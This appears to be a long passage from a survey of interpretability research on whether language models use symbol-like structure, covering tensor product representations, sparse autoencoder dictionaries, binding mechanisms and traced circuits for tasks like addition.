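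Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that modern networks have abilities that used to provide some of the strongest evidence for symbols in the human mind, such as combining ideas and learning quickly. The networks' success doesn't show that these abilities are possible without symbols if networks develop something close to symbols during training, a possibility the results above raise. McCoy and colleagues add that networks may develop such structure only because their training data came from symbolic systems.

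### One code behind four methods

If language models use TPRs, then TPRs should explain why other methods for studying the models' vectors work. Zhang and McCoy tested this by fitting a single TPR to a model's vectors and deriving four common methods from it. They mainly used 29,645 sentences of the form "the doctor will see the student". They studied three language models, taking the last layer's vector at the full stop, and three embedding models, which produce one vector for a whole text so that a program can search for similar texts.

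They measure how well the TPR fits using R², the share of the variation in the vectors that the TPR accounts for. R² was between 0.90 and 0.94 for the embedding models and between 0.64 and 0.74 for the language models. They suggest that the language models score lower because these models weren't trained to represent a sentence in the vector for its full stop. About a third of the variation in the language models' vectors remains unexplained, even though the sentences differ in only three words.

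The first method is the additive analogy, as in king − man + woman ≈ queen. If sentences have TPRs, then subtracting the vector for "the doctor will see the student" from the one for "the lawyer will see the student" cancels the terms for the verb and the object and leaves

W((lawyer − doctor) ⊗ subject)

Adding the same difference should therefore change "doctor" to "lawyer" in the vector for any sentence of this form. Zhang and McCoy calculated such differences from the fitted TPR, without running the model on the extra sentences. Analogies made with these differences were at least as accurate as those made in the usual way from three of the model's own vectors.

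The second method is the linear probe. Zhang and McCoy built probes without training them, by approximately reversing W and then unbinding the relevant role. Most did nearly as well as trained probes, although for ModernBERT, one of the embedding models, the constructed subject probe was right 90% of the time, compared with 99% for the trained one. The constructed probes also tended to fail where trained probes did. In a small network that reverses number sequences, a trained probe identified the first number only 59% of the time, and the constructed probe 57%. Yet the network's own decoder reversed nearly every sequence correctly when given the fitted TPR, so the network can use information that a linear probe can't fully recover.

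The third is the sparse autoencoder, a network that researchers train to rewrite hidden states as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary. Instead of training one, Zhang and McCoy calculated a dictionary from the TPR, with one entry for each of the 159 pairs of word and role. In the language models, it captured 98–99% of the variation, far more than the TPR itself. The TPR treats each pair as either present or absent, whereas the autoencoder takes the real vector as input and can give each pair a different strength in every sentence. The language models may therefore represent the same subject more strongly in some sentences than in others, which would fit limitivism. But 159 adjustable strengths could also absorb variation unrelated to the subject, verb or object.

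The last method, activation patching, copies activations from one run of a model into another. Given the prompt "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", the model should continue with "actor". Researchers can change this to "linguist" by copying in activations from a run on the corresponding sentence about a linguist. Zhang and McCoy instead used the TPR to calculate the difference between the two runs, and applied that difference at every layer and token in turn. The effects were almost identical to those of ordinary patching, with a correlation above 0.999 in all three language models. Both versions work at the subject in early layers and at the last token in late ones.

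One formula can replace four separately developed tools, which is useful, but this agreement is weaker evidence for tensor products than it looks. Suppose a model had unrelated vectors for lawyer-as-subject and lawyer-as-object. The difference between lawyer-as-subject and doctor-as-subject would still be the same in every sentence, so analogies and patching would work just as well. A dictionary with one entry per word-role pair would also work. The fitted TPRs also had more dimensions than there were words and roles, so they could have represented every pair separately.

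Zhang and McCoy's evidence for shared structure comes from a further experiment with withheld pairs, which they describe as exploratory. They left seven nouns out of the subject position and seven others out of the object position when fitting the TPR to the embedding models. The average R² fell only from 0.97 on familiar pairs to 0.95 on sentences with unfamiliar ones. This agrees with McCoy and colleagues' results, but most of the sentences with unfamiliar pairs contained only one, so two of their three terms were familiar.

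### What the experiments leave open

In all these experiments, people supplied the roles. For GPT-OSS, McCoy and colleagues wrote a separate procedure for each task that labels every token, for instance as the subject noun or as the third token in a function's definition. The TPR is therefore given an analysis that GPT-OSS has to compute. Some of the distinctions between roles may also exist only in the researchers' labels, as with the bidirectional roles for letters. For example, McCoy and colleagues used the same roles at every layer, though they think different layers probably represent different things.

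Paul Soulos and colleagues had a network learn the roles by itself in their 2020 study of SCAN. McCoy and colleagues expect something similar will be necessary for ordinary text. It would be hard to list by hand all the positions a word can occupy in a conversation or a novel.

The texts were also much simpler than ordinary language. They came from templates, every word was a single token, and in the three language tasks no noun, verb or adjective could occur twice in a sentence. The experiments therefore did not test whether a model can keep two doctors apart in a sentence like "The doctor who helped the other doctor left". Even with these restrictions, the analysis of GPT-OSS took more than 3,000 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors. The researchers also needed access to the models' internals, and they chose models that could run on a single processor, so the results may not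 carry over to the largest systems.

The experiments also don't show how a language model computes these vectors. McCoy and colleagues suspect that attention is involved, because an attention head matches a query from one token with a key from another, and their best roles also combine the positions of two tokens. GPT-OSS could use one mechanism that binds any noun to the subject role, or many narrower ones, as OthelloGPT seems to do for its board.

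## Evidence from learned dictionaries of features

In the tensor product experiments, researchers chose the parts in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns its dictionary from the hidden states. If the dictionary's entries were a language model's constituents, researchers would not have to guess the fillers and roles. The method assumes that hidden states look tangled because of superposition, meaning that they represent more features than they have dimensions.

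### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, but the model needs three features. It can space their directions evenly, 120 degrees apart:

cats = (1, 0)

dogs = (−0.5, 0.87)

mice = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of these vectors is about −0.5. If only cats is present, the hidden state is (1, 0), and its dot product is 1 with the cats vector and about −0.5 with each of the others. A common type of unit turns negative results into zero, so only cats is detected.

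Features interfere with each other when they occur together. Cats and dogs add up to (0.5, 0.87), whose dot products are 0.5 with cats, 0.5 with dogs and −1 with mice. The detectors pick out the right animals, but at half strength. All three animals add up to (0, 0), which is also the vector for no animals at all. Superposition therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) used small networks to study superposition, which helps explain why one unit often responds to several unrelated things.

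A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the packing in two steps. An encoder computes a strength zᵢ for each dictionary entry, setting most strengths to zero. A decoder then adds up the entries' vectors dᵢ in those proportions:

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ + b

where b is a fixed vector. Training makes ĥ as close as possible to the real hidden state while keeping few entries active, either by penalising activity or by allowing only the k largest strengths. In the toy example, a good dictionary would contain the three animals' directions. For GPT-2's smallest version, whose hidden states have 768 numbers, researchers often use 16,384 entries.

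### Two ways to distribute a code

Van Gelder had already defined distributed representation as superposition in 1991, but in a broader sense. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* explains that van Gelder did not think extending over many units was enough to make a representation distributed, since a mental image can do that too. Two items are superposed in van Gelder's sense if the same resources represent both, which is a matter of degree. The vector for "dogs jump" meets this definition even though it has two dimensions for its two concepts.

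In his dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), van Gelder argued that superposed codes are essentially incompatible with symbolic ones because a single point represents many contents at once. Tensor product representations are a counterexample, unless symbols must occupy separate places.

Olah distinguishes superposition from composition, in which a code represents an object by combining independent features such as red and square. Using more of the available space for one leaves less for the other. For example, four units that are each on or off have 2⁴ = 16 patterns, which can represent four features in any combination or 16 items that never occur together, but not both.

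A distributed representation can mix the strategies if some features exclude each other. An object of a single colour is never both red and green, so colours can share one group of units while shapes share another. In a code that Olah borrows from the neuroscientist Thorpe, units A and B together mean green, and D and E together mean square. Green and square are still separate parts of this code, although neither has a unit of its own. A sparse autoencoder should suit codes like this, where only a few features combine at a time.

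### Whether dictionary entries are constituents

Suppose an autoencoder rewrites a sentence's hidden state as a sum of entries for cats, chase and dogs. The entries stand for parts of what the sentence represents, and one fixed operation recovers them, so they look like constituents in van Gelder's functional sense. But the result, which Wattenberg and Viégas call a "bag of features", contains only the entries and their strengths, not who is chasing whom.

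If the model does record this, its method of binding affects what the autoencoder finds. Wattenberg and Viégas consider a network that represents an ordered pair by leaving the first vector, x, alone and multiplying the second, y, by a matrix A:

r = x + Ay

If A turns each vector to a nearly unrelated direction, an autoencoder trained on such sums will probably learn two entries for every concept, v for when it comes first and Av for when it comes second. Wattenberg and Viégas call these "echo features". Tensor products should have the same effect, because binding a word to a role also amounts to multiplying the word's vector by a matrix that depends on the role.

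Cats-first and cats-second are then as unrelated in the dictionary as John-subject and John-object were in the sets of features that Fodor and Pylyshyn rejected. Their objection to atomic labels applies to the dictionary, but not necessarily to the network, where the same matrix A converts every first-place vector into its second-place counterpart. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for such a matrix. If a single transformation paired up many seemingly redundant entries, that would be strong evidence that the network has structure missing from the dictionary.

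Echoes could also mislead someone who wants to change a model's behaviour. Suppose a layer adds information about the previous token to each token's vector, using the formula above. Toxic content then has two directions, v for the current token and Av for the previous one. If prompts usually end in a harmless word, a probe trained on the last token would learn Av. But making the model's text less toxic might require reducing both, by different amounts. Wattenberg and Viégas speculate that this could explain reports that the best direction for predicting a behaviour often isn't the best one for controlling it.

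If the model binds by multiplication, m concepts can produce up to m² pairs, each a possible entry. Many pairs would be too rare for the autoencoder to learn, so it might have entries for "inspiring" and "architecture" but miss the direction for "inspiring architecture". Real dictionaries do contain many variants of the same concept. Wattenberg and Viégas looked at an early study of sparse autoencoders by Trenton Bricken and colleagues and found no entry for English prepositions in general, but one for prepositions in scientific and statistical text and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry. If researchers could factor such entries into a preposition part and a topic part, the dictionary would be shorter and would show how its entries are related.

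### Entries that split and merge

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough dictionary would contain a model's true features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete, and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

To test whether a dictionary was complete, the researchers moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and measured whether the smaller ones then reconstructed hidden states better. They used eight dictionaries for GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 entries, and two for the larger Gemma 2 2B. Entries that resembled nothing in the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstruction, so it had been missing information. For example, GPT-2's dictionary of 1,536 entries has an entry for the phrase "make sure" that has no counterpart in the dictionary of 768.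 Entries that did resemble existing ones usually made the reconstruction worse, because the dictionary then included the same information twice.

Larger dictionaries are more complete, but their entries are less likely to be atomic. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six entries, one for each colour and one for each shape, are enough to describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. A dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, needs only one active at a time, so training for sparsity favours the larger dictionary even though it adds no information.

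The same thing can happen in the toy example with animals. If cats and dogs often occur together, a dictionary can add a fourth entry in the direction of their sum, (0.5, 0.87). When both animals are present, the dot product is 1 with the new entry and 0.5 with the entries for cats and dogs. When only cats are present, it is 1 with cats and 0.5 with the new entry. If an entry activates only when its dot product is clearly above 0.5, exactly one entry is active in each case and the reconstruction is perfect. The autoencoder then represents the combination with a single entry, although the network never stored it separately.

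Leask and colleagues broke such entries down by training a second autoencoder on the vectors of a dictionary with 49,152 entries. It rewrote each vector as a sum of about four parts, drawn from a set of 2,304. The entry for Albert Einstein became a sum of parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To check that such breakdowns made sense, they gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of an entry's parts and asked it to pick the entry from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

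The parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the original entries, so the representation of Einstein is not just the sum of the listed parts. Some of the parts are also not constituents in the sense of the systematicity debate. A blue square combines blue with square, and a systematic network should be able to recombine them. But being a scientist relates to Einstein more as being unmarried relates to being a bachelor, which Fodor and Pylyshyn regarded as a matter of definition. *Superpositional connectionism* (1993) makes the related point that recognisably classical systems can also break concepts into small features. Breaking down the representation of Einstein in this way therefore doesn't show whether the model can bind Einstein to different roles.

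### Dictionaries that differ between runs

A canonical set of features should also appear every time a dictionary is trained. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the entries of two dictionaries to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same entry in the other dictionary, each with a similarity of at least 0.7 out of 1.

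Two dictionaries of about 32,000 entries, learned in separate training runs on the small language model Pythia 160M, shared only 42% of their entries. For Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of 131,000 entries shared 30%. Across nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the entries in a typical one had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these unmatched entries seemed meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another run responded to fragments of longer words. Overlap increased with longer training but was lower for larger dictionaries.

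Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report more encouraging results from 96 dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of a dictionary's entries reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. Removing the stable entries damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable entries were more often about spelling, capital letters or punctuation. The unstable share fell with more training but levelled off at about 8%.

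The unstable entries differed from run to run, but together they spanned nearly the same region of the activation space, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions. They gave each of 80 features its own direction and confined another 20 to a single plane. The autoencoders found the 80 in nearly every run, but an entry for one of the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of axes described the plane equally well.

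Fodor and McLaughlin objected that a vector has no unique decomposition, and comparing dictionaries from different training runs makes this objection measurable. In GPT-2, most of the information that matters for prediction seems to lie in entries that recur across runs, which partly answers the objection. For the other entries, the region of activation space they cover may be a property of the model, while the individual entries depend on the run.

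Stability across training runs also helps check whether a model has any learned features to find. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on an untrained copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Automatically generated descriptions of the dictionary entries still scored well, but hardly any of the entries reappeared between runs. A convincing description is therefore weak evidence that an entry is one of the model's own parts.

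### Circles of days

Dictionaries can also disagree because some features may not be single directions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) define when a multidimensional feature is more than a collection of smaller ones. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that vary independently, like latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, like breeds of dog. Points around a circle meet neither condition. Knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, so the two are not independent, and both are usually active at once.

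To find such features, Engels and colleagues grouped dictionary entries that pointed in similar directions, then looked at how each group reconstructed the hidden states. In GPT-2, they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in the right order. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. An ordinary dictionary represents such a circle with many separate entries, so here the natural part is the group rather than the entry.

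They then asked models questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. On similar questions about months, Llama got 143 of 144. In both models, the researchers replaced the position on the circle with that of another day or month, and set the rest of the hidden state to its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state, so the circle matters for the calculation. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 8 of the 49 questions about days right, so a model can have such a representation without being able to use it for a given task.

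*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) generalises the idea by treating the hidden state as a sum of points, one from each manifold present, where a manifold is a curve or surface in activation space. The linear representation hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a straight ray. An autoencoder can capture a curved manifold with a small group of entries whose strengths change smoothly along it. It can also break the manifold into pieces and assign each to a different entry, which makes one concept look like many.

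However, a model may not represent a continuous quantity even when its vectors lie on a smooth curve. Engels and colleagues found that phrases like "very late on Monday" shift Monday's vector towards Tuesday's, as if the circle were a continuous scale of time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved a day's vector by at most 6 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", moved the vector about as far as clock times did. Pushing the vector halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equal push in another direction, which did encode time of day, changed it by one to two hours.

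Gupta and colleagues also moved an early layer's vector around the circle in equal steps. The later layers changed little when the vector was near a day and quickly when it was between days. Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days mostly moved the vector along one day's spoke towards the centre, not to a point between the two days. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven discrete states arranged in a circle.

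This matters for the dispute between implementationalism and limitivism because, if later layers largely ignore small departures from "Monday", a continuous and slightly noisy code can behave much like a discrete symbol. But the evidence comes from a concept that is already discrete, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work. Part of the effect also comes from the model having a separate output token for each day.

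### Dictionaries with structure

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, try to repair the bag of features by letting entries interact. They cite both Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge and Smolensky's tensor products as motivation. Their encoder is an ordinary one, but the decoder adds a vector for every pair and every triple of active entries:

ĥ = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ + λ₂ Σ zᵢzⱼdᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σ zᵢzⱼzₖdᵢⱼₖ

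where λ₂ and λ₃ set how much the pairs and triples count. When the entries for star and coffee are both active, their product can add a direction for Starbucks that neither has alone. A dictionary with 16,384 entries has about 134 million pairs, too many for each to have its own freely chosen vector. PolySAE therefore builds the vectors for all pairs from a small set of shared directions, 64 in a typical case, which makes the autoencoder for GPT-2 only about 3% larger.

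Koromilas and colleagues tested this on four language models with three kinds of sparse autoencoder. The autoencoders reconstructed hidden states about as well as before, but individual entries predicted properties such as a text's language or topic more accurately. The average gain was about 8 points on a 100-point accuracy measure, ranging from about 12 for GPT-2, the smallest model, to 3 for Gemma 2 2B, the largest. The strength of an interaction had almost no correlation (0.06) with how often its two entries occurred together, so the products don't just reflect common pairings. GPT-4o-mini judged 12% of 70,000 interactions to be a clear match for the combined concept.

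They also steered GPT-2 by adding the directions for two entries to its hidden states. With PolySAE's entries for Canada and oil, GPT-2 completed a sentence about a controversial pipeline with "Keystone XL", whereas an ordinary dictionary's entries led to "Trans Mountain". But these edits used only the sum dᵢ + dⱼ, so they show that PolySAE learns better directions for single entries, not that GPT-2 uses the product terms.

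PolySAE also solves a different problem from the one Fodor and Pylyshyn raised. Its decoder's output depends only on which entries are active and how strongly. If cats, chase and dogs are active, the products are the same whichever animal does the chasing. Adding entries for subject and object does not help, because all four pairings of animal and role would then be active together. PolySAE could still work for a token whose vector contains just one word and one role, but then the encoder has already separated the bindings.

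Starbucks is also an odd example of compositionality, because nobody could work out its meaning from "star" and "coffee". A better test would be to leave some ordinary pairs, such as a colour with a shape, out of the autoencoder's training and check whether the shared directions predict their vectors.

Other repairs organise the entries by importance or level of detail. Gerasimov and colleagues tested a hierarchical dictionary, which must reconstruct hidden states well with few active entries and better as more become active. It cut the share of unstable entries from 9.8% to 2.8% and raised the share of stable ones from 52% to 72%, but it explained slightly less of the variation in hidden states (87.6% instead of 89.2%). The extra structure makes the parts more reproducible, but it doesn't relate cats in one role to cats in another. In *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl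 and colleagues (2026) count only a handful of very recent studies that focus on multiplicative structure.

### Useful without being unique

Many researchers now defend dictionaries on practical grounds. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as one useful way of dividing the activation space. Similarly, a country can have one map of its counties and another of its river basins, each accurate for its purpose.

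The weekday circle illustrates this usefulness. Engels and colleagues found a plane containing the circle by grouping dictionary entries from layer 8 of Mistral 7B. Edits in that plane still changed the model's answers when made at layer 6, but layer 6 edits in a plane they had found with an ordinary probe at layer 8 had almost no effect. In this case the dictionary led to a better part than the more direct method did, even though no single entry was that part. Gerasimov and colleagues also made dictionaries more stable by pooling entries from several runs, keeping those that reappeared most often, and training briefly from there. The resulting dictionary reconstructed hidden states almost as well as a standard one.

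This kind of usefulness is not enough to explain systematicity. Researchers also need to know how entries such as cats-as-subject and cats-as-object are related. They could look for the relation by fitting a tensor product to the dictionary or by searching for the matrix that Wattenberg and Viégas describe. Some entries might not reappear in a second training run, so researchers who build circuits from them can train another dictionary and check whether the resulting circuit has the same parts.

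## Evidence from circuits traced in language models

Fodor and Pylyshyn required a classical system to have constituents and operations that act on them according to their form. A dictionary of features describes what a model stores, but not the steps by which the model uses it. Researchers trace circuits to find those steps, often by patching activations from one run of the model into another.

### Labels that tie a name to a fact

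Suppose a text puts Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asks where Bob lives. The model can't have learned the answer in training, because Bob's home is known only from the text. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that the model gives each pair a label, which they call a binding ID, and adds it to the vectors of both members. For pair number k,

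vector at the name = f(name) + b(k)

vector at the country = g(country) + c(k)

The model then answers by finding the country whose label matches the name's label.

Adding works here because the tokens keep separate vectors, with France and its label in one and Thailand and its label in another. Adding could not bind cats and dogs to their roles within a single sum.

Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between two labels, since a label cannot be observed on its own. They averaged the vectors of countries in second place over many texts and subtracted the average for countries in first place. The countries cancel out, leaving c(2) − c(1). Adding this difference to the first country's vector and subtracting it from the second's should swap the labels without changing the countries. They did this with LLaMA 30B, and did the same for the names. The table gives the share of answers that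 still followed the original text.

| Labels swapped on | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 99% | 100% |
| The countries | 0% | 3% |
| The names | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping both sets of labels restores the original answers, because the labels match again. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

The labels don't simply record a token's position in the text. When Feng and Steinhardt changed the position information so that the two names traded places, the answers stayed nearly the same. The labels also form a continuous space. Mixtures of two labels usually worked as labels too, but when the labels of the two pairs were very close together, the model's accuracy fell to about chance (50%).

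Every sufficiently large model that Feng and Steinhardt tested in the Pythia and LLaMA families used such labels, and the swaps worked better in larger models. Labels also carried over between some tasks. In texts with three pairs, they replaced the labels with ones estimated from another task. Accuracy was 80% with labels from a task about fruit and 71% with labels from one about coloured shapes, compared with 88% for the task's own labels and 33% for guessing. With labels from short biographies it was only 47%, and for one question-answering task the model used a different mechanism. *Cognitively Inspired Interpretability in Large Neural Networks* (Leshinskaya and Webb, 2025), a set of symposium abstracts, includes a follow-up by Feng in which a method for decoding the labels, trained only on simple templates, also worked on short stories and Spanish translations.

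These results fit the implementationalist's prediction that the same constituent serves in every role, since France contributes the same vector whichever label it has. The labels also resemble variables, because they contain no information about Alice or France. But the main experiments used only two or three pairs, and the mechanism might not work for twenty.

### Three routes to the same answer

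Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested longer lists. The prevailing view was that a model identifies the relevant clause by its position, such as second, and retrieves the answer from there. They call this the positional mechanism and propose two others. In the lexical mechanism, the model looks for the item paired with the name in the question. In the reflexive mechanism, it follows a pointer directly to the answer's token.

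The three normally lead to the same word, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed pairs of prompts that separate them. One prompt pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and the question is what Tim loves. The other pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied the last token's hidden state, at the layer just before the model retrieves the answer, from the run about Ann into the run about Tim.

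| What the copied hidden state contains | Answer it should produce |
|---|---|
| The position "second clause" | jam |
| The name Ann | ale |
| A pointer to pie | pie |
| Nothing the model uses | tea |

With 20 groups of three items each, the positional mechanism controlled Gemma 2 2B's answers when it pointed to the first or last group. When it pointed to the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the others came from groups near the one it pointed to, so the model seemed to encode position only roughly. The other two mechanisms were more precise. The lexical one mattered most when the answer was the last item in a group, and the reflexive one when it was the first.

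This division arises because attention lets a token draw only on earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" therefore can't contain anything about tea. The model can't answer who loves tea by searching for a name marked with tea, so it needs some earlier step that produces a pointer to Tim.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the supposed pointer was just the answer itself. They made the answer in the second prompt "cod", a word that didn't occur in the first. Copying the hidden state into the first prompt at the same layer did not make the model answer "cod", but copying it one layer later did. So at the earlier layer the model had only a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the first prompt.

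They combined the mechanisms in a formula that gives each group i a score:

score(i) = position term + lexical term + reflexive term

The position term is a bell curve centered on the position in the copied state, and it is wider when that position is in the middle of the list. Each of the other terms adds a bonus to a single group. On a scale where 1 means the predicted probabilities are identical to the model's, the formula scored 0.95 on average. A purely positional rule scored 0.44, lower than giving every group the same probability (0.50). The formula's score is slightly inflated because the model's probabilities were averaged over 150 interventions for each combination of positions, which removes much of the variation between prompts.

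The pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights, though seven of these were tested on only two of the ten tasks. It also held with moderate amounts of filler text between the groups, but with 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism weakened and the position became very imprecise for the first half of the list.

A classical machine would need only one way to look up what Ann loves. The model combines several, and they interfere with one another. For example, the lexical signal gets stronger when it and the positional signal point to nearby places in the list. Limitivists can cite this as the kind of detail their view needs, because the errors depend on something measurable. The positional signal is reliable in short lists but blurs as the list grows. An implementationalist could attribute the blurring to limited memory, but would find it harder to explain in that way why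 one signal changes another's strength.

### Following variables through a program

Looking up a fact takes one step, but classical rules can also apply to their own results. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) studies a task that requires this. A program might contain the lines b = 8, q = b and z = q, then ask for z. Finding the answer, 8, requires going from z to q, from q to b, and from b to 8. Each program had 17 lines, with chains of up to four steps and other chains that were irrelevant to the answer.

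Wu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million weights on 450,000 of these programs. At first it learned only that the answer is a digit, and its accuracy was about 12%. Accuracy then jumped to 56% when it began choosing the number on the first or second line, a good guess because long chains tend to start there. Much later it reached over 99.9% accuracy on new programs.

To trace the final network's method, they patched in activations from a program with a different number at the start of the chain, and looked for places where this made the network answer with the new number. In the example, the value moves from the token 8 to the b in q = b, then to the q in z = q, and finally to the question. One attention head takes part in the second and third steps of the chain. In Davies's terms, it is a common cause of the network's success at different steps, much like a rule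 that applies again to its own output.

Numbers and variable names also occupy different directions in the hidden states. Swapping only the 10 directions for numbers changed the answer as predicted 92% of the time, and swapping only the 26 for names did so 87% of the time.

However, the network kept its early guess. When the answer is on the first line, the first layers often move the number directly to the last token instead of passing it along the chain. The step-by-step mechanism overrides this shortcut when the shortcut would give the wrong answer. The network therefore reaches correct answers in different ways depending on the line, and its near-perfect score does not show this.

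The experiment shows that training can produce a general operation on variables, but it is limited evidence of systematicity. The test programs came from the same generator as the training programs, so the network had almost certainly seen every letter in every position during training. Each further step in the chain also uses later layers, so a network with 12 layers can't follow arbitrarily long chains. Fodor and Pylyshyn could accept that as a limit on memory, but they would find it harder to accept the shortcut, which depends on a number's position rather than on the program's instructions.

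*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang et al., 2025) describes operations on variables in models trained on ordinary text. The prompts illustrate a pattern such as ABA with triples of unrelated words and leave the last triple unfinished. Attention heads in early layers turn the words into variables according to which ones match. Heads in middle layers predict the next variable, and heads in later layers retrieve the word it stands for, so the middle step can work the same way whatever the words are. But the patterns depend only on whether words are the same, which is one of the simplest relations.

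Results for other relations are mixed. Leshinskaya and Webb also include work by Gustaw Opiełka and Claire Stevenson, who found heads that represent relations such as "is the opposite of" and "is a translation of". These heads represent each relation in the same way across languages and question formats, and they influence the model's answer. They do not encode "comes before" or "comes after" linearly, as they do the other relations.

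Idan Blank's contribution to the symposium addresses the classical condition more directly. Blank looked at attention heads that specialise in a grammatical relation, such as the one between a verb and its object, because they seemed most likely to ignore meaning. Even these heads respond to how plausible the sentence is, whereas a rule that depends only on form should treat "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the moon" alike. The finding counts against a strictly classical account of these heads, but it doesn't make them less humanlike, because people's grammatical processing is also sensitive to plausibility.

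### Tracing features from prompt to answer

These studies began with a hypothesis about a particular task, whereas Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a method that can suggest hypotheses as well as test them. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a substitute for the parts of its layers that process each token separately, built from 30 million features of which only a few are active at a time. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph, a diagram of the active features and how strongly each influences the others and the answer. These graphs are huge, so they removed the weaker connections and grouped similar features by hand.

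Given a prompt about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the model itself and activated features for California, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

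This looks like a capital-finding operation that accepts different states as input. But it is less uniform than a rule, because the researchers sometimes had to activate the new features much more strongly when they replaced Texas with places that are not US states. The model also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas, so it combines reasoning with association, as the program-reading network did.

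### How a language model adds

Addition is a good test because the classical procedure is familiar. Schoolchildren add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9, writing down 5, carrying 1, and then adding 3, 5 and 1. Claude 3.5 Haiku described this procedure when Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had got 95, but its attribution graph shows a different one.

One path in the graph estimates the size of the answer by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "near 92". Another path works out the last digit, using a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which activates features for answers that end in 5. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92. The model combines a rough estimate with a memorised table of last digits to get an exact answer without carrying. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for the rough size of the inputs, the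 last-digit path did not change, so the two paths are separate parts.

The feature for 6 plus 9 is also active outside arithmetic problems. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it was active when the model had to predict the year, 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998. In (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 contribute to the intermediate result but also push the model towards answering "9". Other features that respond to the form of the expression help steer the model to 27.

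Other researchers describe addition differently. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that models represent numbers partly as positions on circles, like the hours on a clock. On a circle with ten positions, each step is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180, the position of 5. A network can do this with the formulas

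cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

All four products on the right are entries in the tensor product of (cos x, sin x) and (cos y, sin y), so here multiplying two vectors is a way to calculate as well as to store. A model can use circles of different sizes to represent different aspects of a number, and a separate direction to represent its magnitude.

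Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues instead describe a "bag of heuristics". Each of many units responds to a simple pattern, such as an answer within a certain range or with a certain last digit, and raises the probability of the answers that fit. No single unit computes the sum, but the right answer gets support from the most units.

These accounts overlap. The paths Lindsey and colleagues found are made up of heuristics in Nikankin's sense, and a last digit is a position on a circle of ten. Some features, such as those for answers that begin with particular digits, don't fit the trigonometric account. But the apparent table of last digits might partly be an artefact of the method. A learned dictionary tends to break a circle into separate entries, as it did with the days of the week, so a single rotation could look like a hundred memorised sums.

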